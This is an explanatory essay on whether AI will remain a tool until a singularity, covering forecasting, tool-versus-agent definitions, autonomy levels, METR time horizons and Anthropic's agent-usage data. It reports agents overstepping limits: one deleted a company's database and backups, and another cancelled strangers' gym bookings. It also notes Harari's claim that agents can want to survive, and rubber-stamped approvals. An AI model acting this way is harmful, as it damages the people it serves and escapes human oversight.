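# Will AI Remain a Tool Until a Singularity, and When Is the Singularity Expected?

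## What the claim says

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) involve a "singularity", a period of change so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. A common view is that AI is a tool and will remain one until the singularity, which will come in about ten to fifteen years, or about 2036 to 2041 counting from the end of 2026. Here, a "tool" is a system for which a person sets the goals and chooses or approves the important steps.

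Writers usually publish only parts of this view. Batra, in *AI is a tool, not an agent*, argues that superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) is now inevitable, and that the challenge is to keep AI a tool. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, takes a similar but more guarded view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that people should think of AI as "normal technology" unless and until some break occurs, for instance because AI systems start to improve themselves. He and Sayash Kapoor set out that framework a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they reject the picture of AI as "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". A normal technology is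 not quite the same as a tool, and Narayanan sets a condition without a date, but he too treats AI as a familiar kind of technology up to a possible break and as something else afterwards.

### Three claims in one

The common view combines three claims:

1. A singularity will occur.
2. It will occur within ten to fifteen years of 2026.
3. AI systems will remain tools until it does.

Claim 2 can be true only if claim 1 is. Claim 3 is separate, and evidence about dates does little to support it. For example, a survey of researchers' guesses about when a singularity will come is not evidence of who will be approving AI systems' decisions in 2033. The view as a whole cannot be more probable than its least probable part.

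The claim can go wrong in several ways. Suppose AI systems take over most AI research in the 2030s, and progress speeds up for some years but then levels off because each further improvement is harder to find. By 2070 no singularity has occurred, and AI may well still be a tool. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, describes such a levelling-off in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), but also considers an explosive acceleration credible. The economist John Quiggin is more dismissive. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) likens superhuman AI to fusion power and reprints a 2005 book review that, by Quiggin's account, already covered nearly all of the claims now in circulation.

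The predicted date could be too late or too early. If a company automates its research in 2028 and the world is changing beyond recognition by 2030, people who had counted on at least ten years will have had about three. If the same thing happens in 2075, claim 1 is right but claim 2 is very wrong.

AI could also stop being a tool long before any singularity. In 2030, for example, a wholesaler might let software choose its suppliers, set its prices and sign its contracts without anyone approving each decision, and competitors might copy it. If technology and the economy continued at roughly their usual pace, there would be no singularity, but claim 3 would be false. *Three AI Futures*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes separate futures in which humans merge with superintelligent machines or a huge array of autonomous AI agents provides services. It describes the merger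 as unlikely and the spread of agents as a real threat.

### From language model to agent

Most of the systems in this debate consist of a language model with other software around it. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts which text is likely to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers make one. They first run billions or trillions of examples through the model. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Over weeks or months, these strengths come to encode patterns in language and a good deal of information about the world. In a second stage, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct, such as answers to mathematics problems. They then combine the model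 with other components to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window and web access.

A plain language model answers a question and then stops. Between prompts, it is "just a static mathematical object", according to a July 2026 article from the University of Sydney.

An agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps, acts, observes the result and continues. Developers make one by running a model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as plan, act, observe and repeat, and does not count a system without it as an AI agent.

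For example, a person might ask an agent to find out why a web page loads slowly and fix it. A program sends the model the request and a list of available actions. The model writes about what to try, then produces a command to run a speed test. The program runs the test and adds the result to the model's next input, showing that one photograph takes four seconds to load. On the next pass, the model produces a command to compress the photograph, and on the one after that, a command to repeat the test. When the model then produces text with no command, the program returns that text to the person as the answer. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) stresses how simple this machinery is. At every pass, the model is still only predicting what is likely to come next, and a program carries out any commands. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output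 people would associate with planning in a human, not that it understands or intends anything.

Engineers use the word "tool" differently. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a tool as anything that connects a model to the outside world, from a simple calculator to a whole desktop computer. An agent has tools in this sense, but whether it is itself a tool in the sense of claim 3 depends on how much independence people give it. According to Reid and colleagues, the software that runs the loop can include approval checkpoints, which govern how far the agent decides and acts independently. A developer could make the web-page agent ask permission before every command, or let the same agent, running on the same model, finish the job and report afterwards.

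Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, but every forecast defines it a little differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires it to form and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the methods. An AGI that met only the first definition and had no goals beyond the ones people gave it could conceivably still be a tool.

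Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud and plan for it, but once they are in the first thin mist, they can no longer agree on whether they have entered the cloud. Ord thinks people have already reached that stage with AGI.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of picking one. The table below is an invented example of one person's forecast, made at the end of 2026, for a clearly defined milestone.

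| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 25% | 25% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 45% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 60% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 70% |
| 2047–2051 | 5% | 75% |
| After 2051 | 10% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | |

The mode, the most likely of the five-year periods, is 2027–2031. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is a third of the way through 2037–2041, during 2038. The two are about a decade apart because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone can arrive very late but not before today. Reporting only the mode makes the milestone sound imminent, although this forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that it will not arrive in 2027–2031.

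In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, complains that several newspapers, including the *Guardian*, overlooked this difference and compared the group's old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians. With a lopsided distribution, that comparison makes a forecast seem to have moved later by more than it has. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians and its new most likely year very prominently.

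A single number also hides how uncertain the forecast is. Ord prefers to give a range, from the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving to the date by which it has a 90% chance. In the table, that range starts at the end of 2028 and has no end date, because the forecaster gives the milestone only an 85% chance of ever arriving. Ord adds that academics may offer a named year as a median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

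Two people may both describe this forecast accurately and still think they disagree, if one says the milestone could well arrive within five years and the other says it will probably take more than ten. The phrase "in ten to fifteen years" is also ambiguous. It can mean by the end of 2041, which has a 60% chance, or between the start of 2037 and the end of 2041, which has only a 15% chance. Claim 2 says "within", so it has the first meaning, which is easier to satisfy.

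None of this addresses claim 3, which needs its own probability. If the milestone were a singularity, and the forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI systems would still be tools when it arrived, the whole view would have a 30% chance of being right.

Many published forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. A common condition is that the event happens eventually. Applying this condition to the table means dropping the 15% for "never" and dividing the other probabilities by 0.85. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 then rises from 45% to 53%, and the median moves from 2038 to 2036, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

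Another condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose the same forecaster sees a 20% chance that governments or companies will hold development back for a long time. The chance of arrival by 2036 might be 55% without such a slowdown and 5% with one. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these give the 45% in the table. Someone who quoted only the 55% would make the milestone seem more likely than not by 2036, although the forecaster's overall estimate is below 50%. A whole study can depend on conditions like this. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and they list several things that could interrupt both, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and regulation.

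### Why the milestone needs a name

All of this assumes that people will be able to tell when the milestone has arrived, but with a word like "singularity" they may not. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says the singularity is already here, and the article from the University of Sydney says he is wrong, though both are looking at the same AI systems. Waiting will not settle the disagreement unless they first agree on what would count as a singularity. Nor will it show whether a prediction of "2040" was right if the person making it never said what was supposed to happen then.

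Even a clearly defined capability can have several dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with the capability first exists (probably inside the company that made it), when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. Computer scientists usually forecast the first date and economists the last, so an early forecast from a computer scientist and a late one from an economist can both be right. The gap may be long. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. But software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the delay with electricity is a poor guide to the delay with AI.

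Forecasting sites deal with vagueness by writing down exact conditions, but an exact definition can still be a poor test of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* examines the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. The definition includes general robotic abilities, so an AI that could do any desk job might not meet it. It also leaves out the ability to work towards a goal over a long period, so an AI might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

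Ord's milestone in *Broad timelines* is AI powerful enough to transform civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years over whether this had happened. Ord accepted that the milestone was vague but knew of no exact one that would serve the same purpose. With a more precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of the jobs people now do remotely, forecasters would have to estimate how hard the last few of those jobs are to automate, including any that the law or personal ties might reserve for a human.

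## Tools, agents and autonomous decision-makers

Whether AI will remain a tool depends partly on what counts as one. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early definition in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent.

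Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores each possible route on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. The driver can follow the route, change the settings to get another or stay at home.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then shows a person the result, including the action's likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in most or all modern software, and so could build either a tool or an agent. Watson, the computer that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, was in "agent mode" when it spoke its answers, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses with a score beside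 each.

*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would list both, and a person could cross out the first. An agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

Karnofsky's tool leaves the action to a person and also has no wants or overall aim. A system can have either property without the other.

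### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides advanced AI into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. According to a participant in the group's next session, *Superintelligence 16*, Bostrom defines the fourth type, the tool, as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

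In a restaurant, for example, an oracle could tell the manager how much flour to buy. A genie told to restock the kitchen would place the order and wait for its next instruction. A sovereign would run the stockroom indefinitely. A spreadsheet that adds up last month's flour would be a tool.

The difference between genies and sovereigns can be small. If the manager tells a genie to "keep the kitchen stocked for the next ten years", it will behave much like a sovereign. A sovereign also doesn't have to be powerful. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI working on its own in an ordinary office job would qualify.

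The same notes suggest that two scales lie behind the four types: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people have in what it does while it runs. A system can be low on both. The example in the notes, called an "autonomous tool", is a hypothetical AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes popular books about them without trying to bring about any particular outcome. It would be a tool under Bostrom's definition even if nobody ever checked its writing, but not under the common view, in which a person chooses or approves the important steps.

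It is also hard to say what has a goal. One participant in *Superintelligence 16* argued that even Google Maps has one, which is to arrange pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. Another preferred to define a tool as something that does nothing until a person prompts it. A third imagined a future Google Maps that sends drivers along different roads to prevent traffic jams. Each driver would see only a suggestion, but the software would in effect manage a whole city's traffic.

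*Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control and use, as opposed to an uncontrollable rival or replacement. By that definition, a system that acts without waiting for human approval could still be a tool if people could reliably direct and stop it.

### Agency by degrees

Other writers treat agency as a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that a motion-sensitive light switch has a little agency, of the most basic kind, because it responds to a stimulus. They attribute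 more agency to a robot vacuum cleaner because it can learn a map of the room and start itself when the floor is dusty.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems on four scales:

- **Autonomy** is how far a system can act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter.
- **Goal complexity** runs from one simple aim to many competing subgoals and, at the top, goals that the system generates itself.
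- **Generality** is the range of tasks it can do.

The table gives four systems' ratings on the four scales, which all run from 0 to 5. The two language models are now old, but the differences between the rows are still instructive.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
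| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, able to operate a computer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the most autonomy, but it is less general than the chatbot. AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude, but it can affect only a game of Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also compare an AI that recommends trades to an investor with one that makes trades worth millions of dollars by itself. Karnofsky sees that as the difference between a tool and an agent, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see it mainly as a difference in efficacy.

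Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry has a similar scale for automated driving, from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where no driver is ever needed.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents by what is left for the user to do. They imagine someone asking for help to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy:

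| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, and they divide the work. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but stops when it needs a password or a decision on a consequential action. |
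| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can watch and switch it off, but cannot steer it. |

The model, the software it can use and the request are the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about an agent's capability.

People use the word "agent" for different levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scale by Morris and colleagues reserves it for the top level, fully autonomous AI, but most systems that people call AI agents are not fully autonomous.

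### Three questions

Three questions are enough to test the claim that AI will remain a tool:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. Who must approve a step before it takes effect?

A system is a tool if a person sets the goal and chooses or approves every consequential step. It is an autonomous decision-maker if it chooses consequential steps that take effect without a person approving each one. A system can therefore be both an agent and a tool if it works out its own steps but a person must approve the consequential ones.

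The approval has to come from a person. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, which makes sense for describing groups of agents. But if one AI approves another's payments and no person reviews them, people are no longer making those decisions.

It is less obvious what it means for a system to choose a step. Shavit and colleagues, in a definition cited by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describe an agentic system as one that works towards its goals without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. This suggests that the engineer, rather than the system, chooses the steps if the engineer has already written down what the system will do in each situation.

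The next table applies the questions to six systems and compares the results with Karnofsky's and Bostrom's definitions. A person sets the goal in every case.

| System | Who chooses the steps | Who approves them | Answer from the three questions | On Karnofsky's definition | On Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | An engineer, in advance | Nobody | Tool | Neither tool nor agent | Tool |
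| Chess engine that suggests moves | The software | The player | Tool | Tool | Oracle |
| Chatbot | The software | The person who uses the answer | Tool | Tool | Oracle |
| Coding agent that asks permission | The software | The programmer | Tool, and also an agent | Close to a tool | Genie |
| The same agent left running overnight | The software | Nobody | Autonomous decision-maker | Agent | Genie |
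| Automated trading system | The software | Nobody | Autonomous decision-maker | Agent | Sovereign |

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on and off without asking anyone. It is still a tool, because it only follows a rule that an engineer wrote. It fits neither of Karnofsky's descriptions, since it neither compares possible actions nor shows anyone a recommendation. It is a tool on Bostrom's definition if following a fixed rule does not count as pursuing a goal, but it is an agent on Russell and Norvig's.

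Karnofsky lists the chess program Rybka as a tool, but it can also play a match by itself, choosing moves that nobody approves. This hardly matters if the worst it can do is lose a game, which is why the test refers to consequential steps. If the same program were playing for someone's savings, it would be an autonomous decision-maker.

A chatbot gives an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. The definitions broadly agree on this case. However, a participant in *Superintelligence 16* argued that many questions have no simple answer, and that an oracle may be "moonlighting as a sovereign" if its choice of what to say has large effects on the world. For example, a patient who always follows a chatbot's treatment recommendations is still formally the one who decides.

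Some coding agents ask permission before running each command. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the agent works out what to try, but the programmer sees each command before it runs and can refuse it. In Bostrom's terms, this is a genie with a preview, because it describes what it will do before doing it. It is also close to Karnofsky's tool, but a request to run one command usually contains less information than he had in mind, such as the likely effects and the alternatives.

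This only works if the programmer reads the requests. After a hundred of them, many people would press "yes" without looking. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and consider preventing it an open problem. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against concluding that a system is not an agent because a person sometimes intervenes, or that people are in control because they have a button for taking over. Approval should count only when the person understands enough to refuse and has time to do so.

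The programmer turns off the agent's permission requests and leaves it running overnight. The model has not changed, but it now belongs in a different category. Zhu and Cai accordingly treat agency as a property of the whole arrangement: the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in, and the authority someone has given it.

Whether the agent is still a tool depends heavily on its environment. It is a tool if it works on a copy of the code and the programmer checks the changes in the morning before customers receive them, but not if it can change the company's live systems. In the first case, a person still approves the step that has consequences. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and tried to solve it by deleting the company's database and all its backups, which a review the next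 morning would have been too late to prevent.

A firm tells its trading software to make a profit within risk limits, and the software buys and sells without anyone approving each trade. If it only follows a rule such as "sell if the price falls by 5%", it resembles the thermostat. If it works out for itself what to trade, it is an autonomous decision-maker. A participant in *Superintelligence 15* classed automated trading systems as sovereigns, along with self-driving cars, and noted that their failures had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

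That discussion took place in 2014, years before ChatGPT. If the common view means that no AI system will make consequential decisions without approval before a singularity, it was already wrong then. Its defenders would presumably reply that trading is a special case because it is a narrow activity in which people have set firm limits. The view is more plausible as a claim about most important decisions, or about general-purpose AI systems, but defending it then requires evidence of how much authority people are giving such systems.

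### Whose goals?

In all six cases a person sets the goal, so a system can become an autonomous decision-maker without choosing its own final goals. Chai and Railton find that people usually set the goal. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination and an engineer gives a coding agent its task, while the system forms the smaller goals needed to achieve them. They point out that humans and other animals also form and change their final goals, so an agent's final goals don't have to be set by someone else.

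An agent's smaller goals can cause trouble even when its main goal is harmless. Raghavan and Schneier describe an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The person had chosen the goal, but nobody had chosen to cancel the reservations, and a person who saw that step beforehand might well have refused.

### What autonomy does not require

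An autonomous decision-maker does not have to be conscious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave human-like mental states out of their account of agency. Their example is a robot that navigates a room and performs complicated tasks there without having anything like a person's beliefs about the room. A trading system can likewise make decisions that lose large sums of money without being conscious. If future AI systems turned out to be conscious, this would raise serious questions about how to treat them, but we would still need to ask who was approving their decisions.

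Acting without approval also doesn't make a system morally responsible. When trading software loses clients' money, blaming the software makes little sense, and the clients will complain to the firm that chose to use it. Autonomy can still make responsibility harder to assign. If the firm bought the software from one company, which had built it on another company's model, each can blame the others. Feng and colleagues cite the difficulty of tracing accountability as one reason to be careful with autonomous agents.

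Researchers disagree more about how autonomy relates to general intelligence. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many more abilities but keeps asking its user for advice. The less capable agent has more autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Morris and colleagues instead expect higher levels of autonomy to come with progress towards AGI. Both views can be right, because greater ability makes it practical to leave a system alone with harder work but does not force anyone to do so, and people already leave simple systems alone with simple work.

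### Harari and Margaryan

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is well known for saying that AI is an agent, not a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels, he argues that earlier inventions left the decisions to people. Someone with a printing press still had to decide what to print, and someone with an atom bomb had to decide which city to destroy. He says AI can make such decisions itself, and gives the examples of banks using it to decide who gets a loan and companies using it to decide who gets a job. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to chop salad or kill someone, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

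Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) holds that an agent must have forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which roughly means that it can plan ahead, act on purpose, regulate its own behaviour and reflect on itself. Margaryan argues that machines cannot currently do these things. Margaryan also objects to portraying AI as a rival to people, because this takes agency away from individuals and gives it to machines or, more accurately, to whoever designs and controls them. Margaryan wants AI to remain an advanced tool that serves human purposes and stays firmly under human control.

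Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "agency". Suppose a bank lets software approve small loans without staff reviewing them. Harari would say that the AI decides who gets a loan. Margaryan could say that the bank's managers decided to lend this way and that the software is their tool. They could agree on every fact about how the bank operates and still describe it differently.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes two traditions behind definitions of agency. In the standard philosophical theory, an action comes from mental states such as beliefs and desires, so an agent needs some kind of mind. Margaryan's requirements are close to this. Other theories look only at what a system does. Wissuchek and Zschech combine two of these and ask whether a system interacts with its surroundings, operates without direct outside control, adapts,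 and behaves in a way that serves some goal. Software can meet all four conditions without having a mind.

At Davos, Harari said there was no evidence that AIs feel anything and that they are "obviously not persons", though the law could treat them as persons, as it already does corporations. Human executives make a corporation's decisions, such as buying another company, but Harari worries that AI could run a corporation without any executives.

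Some of the disagreement is about facts. In Margaryan's view, machines lack planning and self-regulation, but Chai and Railton hold that current AI agents can plan and monitor themselves to some degree. Whether these capacities are enough for forethought depends on whether forethought requires a mind, but researchers can test how well an agent plans and corrects its mistakes.

Harari also makes stronger claims that do not follow from the loan example. At Davos, he said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and compared them to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom, according to legend, a British king hired to fight his enemies, and who then took over the country. But a system can approve loans unsupervised without being at all likely to seize power. Harari also overgeneralizes about AI, since a chatbot that only answers questions leaves the decision to the reader.

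Margaryan's argument gives little support to the prediction that AI will remain a tool in the sense of the common view. A bank could let software make every lending decision, even if the software has no intentions and never reflects on itself. Margaryan could still call the software a tool, but no person would be approving the loans.

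## How autonomously AI systems work in 2026

Software can approve a bank's loans unchecked only if it is good enough at the job and managers are willing to stop reviewing its decisions. Some researchers test how much work an AI system can finish by itself, and others study how much people actually leave to it.

### How METR measures ability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

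METR starts by timing people on tasks. In its original study, according to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success and ended each attempt after eight hours. It left out attempts where people gave up, ran out of time or submitted wrong answers, and took the geometric mean of the remaining times. One very slow person raises a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

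AI models then attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes three collections of tasks: small jobs operating computer software, harder software engineering, and machine learning research engineering. Each model attempts each task about eight times with no time limit, so it fails only by submitting a wrong answer.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and it can be written as:

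P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 80% horizon was much shorter, at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If the 16 hours were exact, these two points would fix the whole curve:

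| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 90% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

The top row is a rough extrapolation, since models also fail short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. But the table shows that the length of task a model can be trusted with depends heavily on the success rate required. A programmer who can discard half the attempts could give this model two days' work at a time. A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred, and has nobody checking the results, could trust it with jobs of about four minutes.

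The interval is wide because when a model passes most of the tasks in a set, the results give little information about where it starts to fail. METR had stopped human attempts at eight hours, so few of its timed tasks were long enough to show this.

In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. METR published a new version with much longer tasks in November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the rate in the original study.

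### What a one-week horizon means

A horizon of one week refers to how long a task would take a person, and a model may finish the same task in an hour. A model with that horizon could not necessarily fill in for an employee who is away for a week, because the employee also deals with colleagues, changing instructions and mistakes that cost money, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that to time ten people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for ten months of skilled work, and some of the people would fail. The lengths of the longest new tasks are therefore estimates.

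The other difficulty is that a computer can check some kinds of work much more easily than others. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems by running its code and rewarding what works. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

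*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates were converted from general benchmark scores, not measured directly by METR, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Still, METR's judgement tasks give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

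### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Some of the data comes from Claude Code, a coding agent whose sessions Anthropic can follow from beginning to end. The rest comes from about a million single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Anthropic could not see the whole sessions these actions came from.

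Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It accepts that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

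Watching an AI system work is a form of supervision, and Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It believes such rules would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer, and that supervisors mainly need to be able to intervene in time. That is reasonable for most code, which programmers can test and undo, but less reassuring when the harm takes only a second, as with the agent that deleted a company's database and backups.

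Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. Anthropic compares this with METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, and suggests that people give agents less freedom than they could handle. But Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. A model might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, so both figures could describe the same task.

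Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff, who saw Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks double between August and December 2025, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest turns also grew smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. If the models' ability had been the only limit, users would probably have suddenly given the agent more freedom after each release. Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

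Claude Code sometimes stops on its own and returns control to the user. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Claude itself classified the data behind these figures, and Claude Code may have asked unnecessary questions or failed to stop when it should have.

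A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions Anthropic examined outside Claude Code. This share fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Few people will approve every step when a job has five hundred steps rather than five.

These figures could overstate or understate human involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a company might have staff who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

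Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk:

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems were running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Watching email and alerting people to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live websites | 4.8 | 3.6 |
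| Looking up patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In these examples, agents had the most freedom where mistakes would do the least damage. Anthropic found a few groups that scored high on both scales, but suspects many were security tests. It could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades involved real money.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Agents are unusually easy to trust with programming, because people can often find out whether code works by running it. A lawyer may have to spend as long checking a contract as writing it. So people may hand over legal work more slowly, or hand it over without checking it properly.

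The study is old by the standards of the field, and its agents ran on weaker models than those available now. Use has since become heavier. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports average use of 20 hours a week, but this figure doesn't measure how closely users were watching.

### How much AI does inside an AI company

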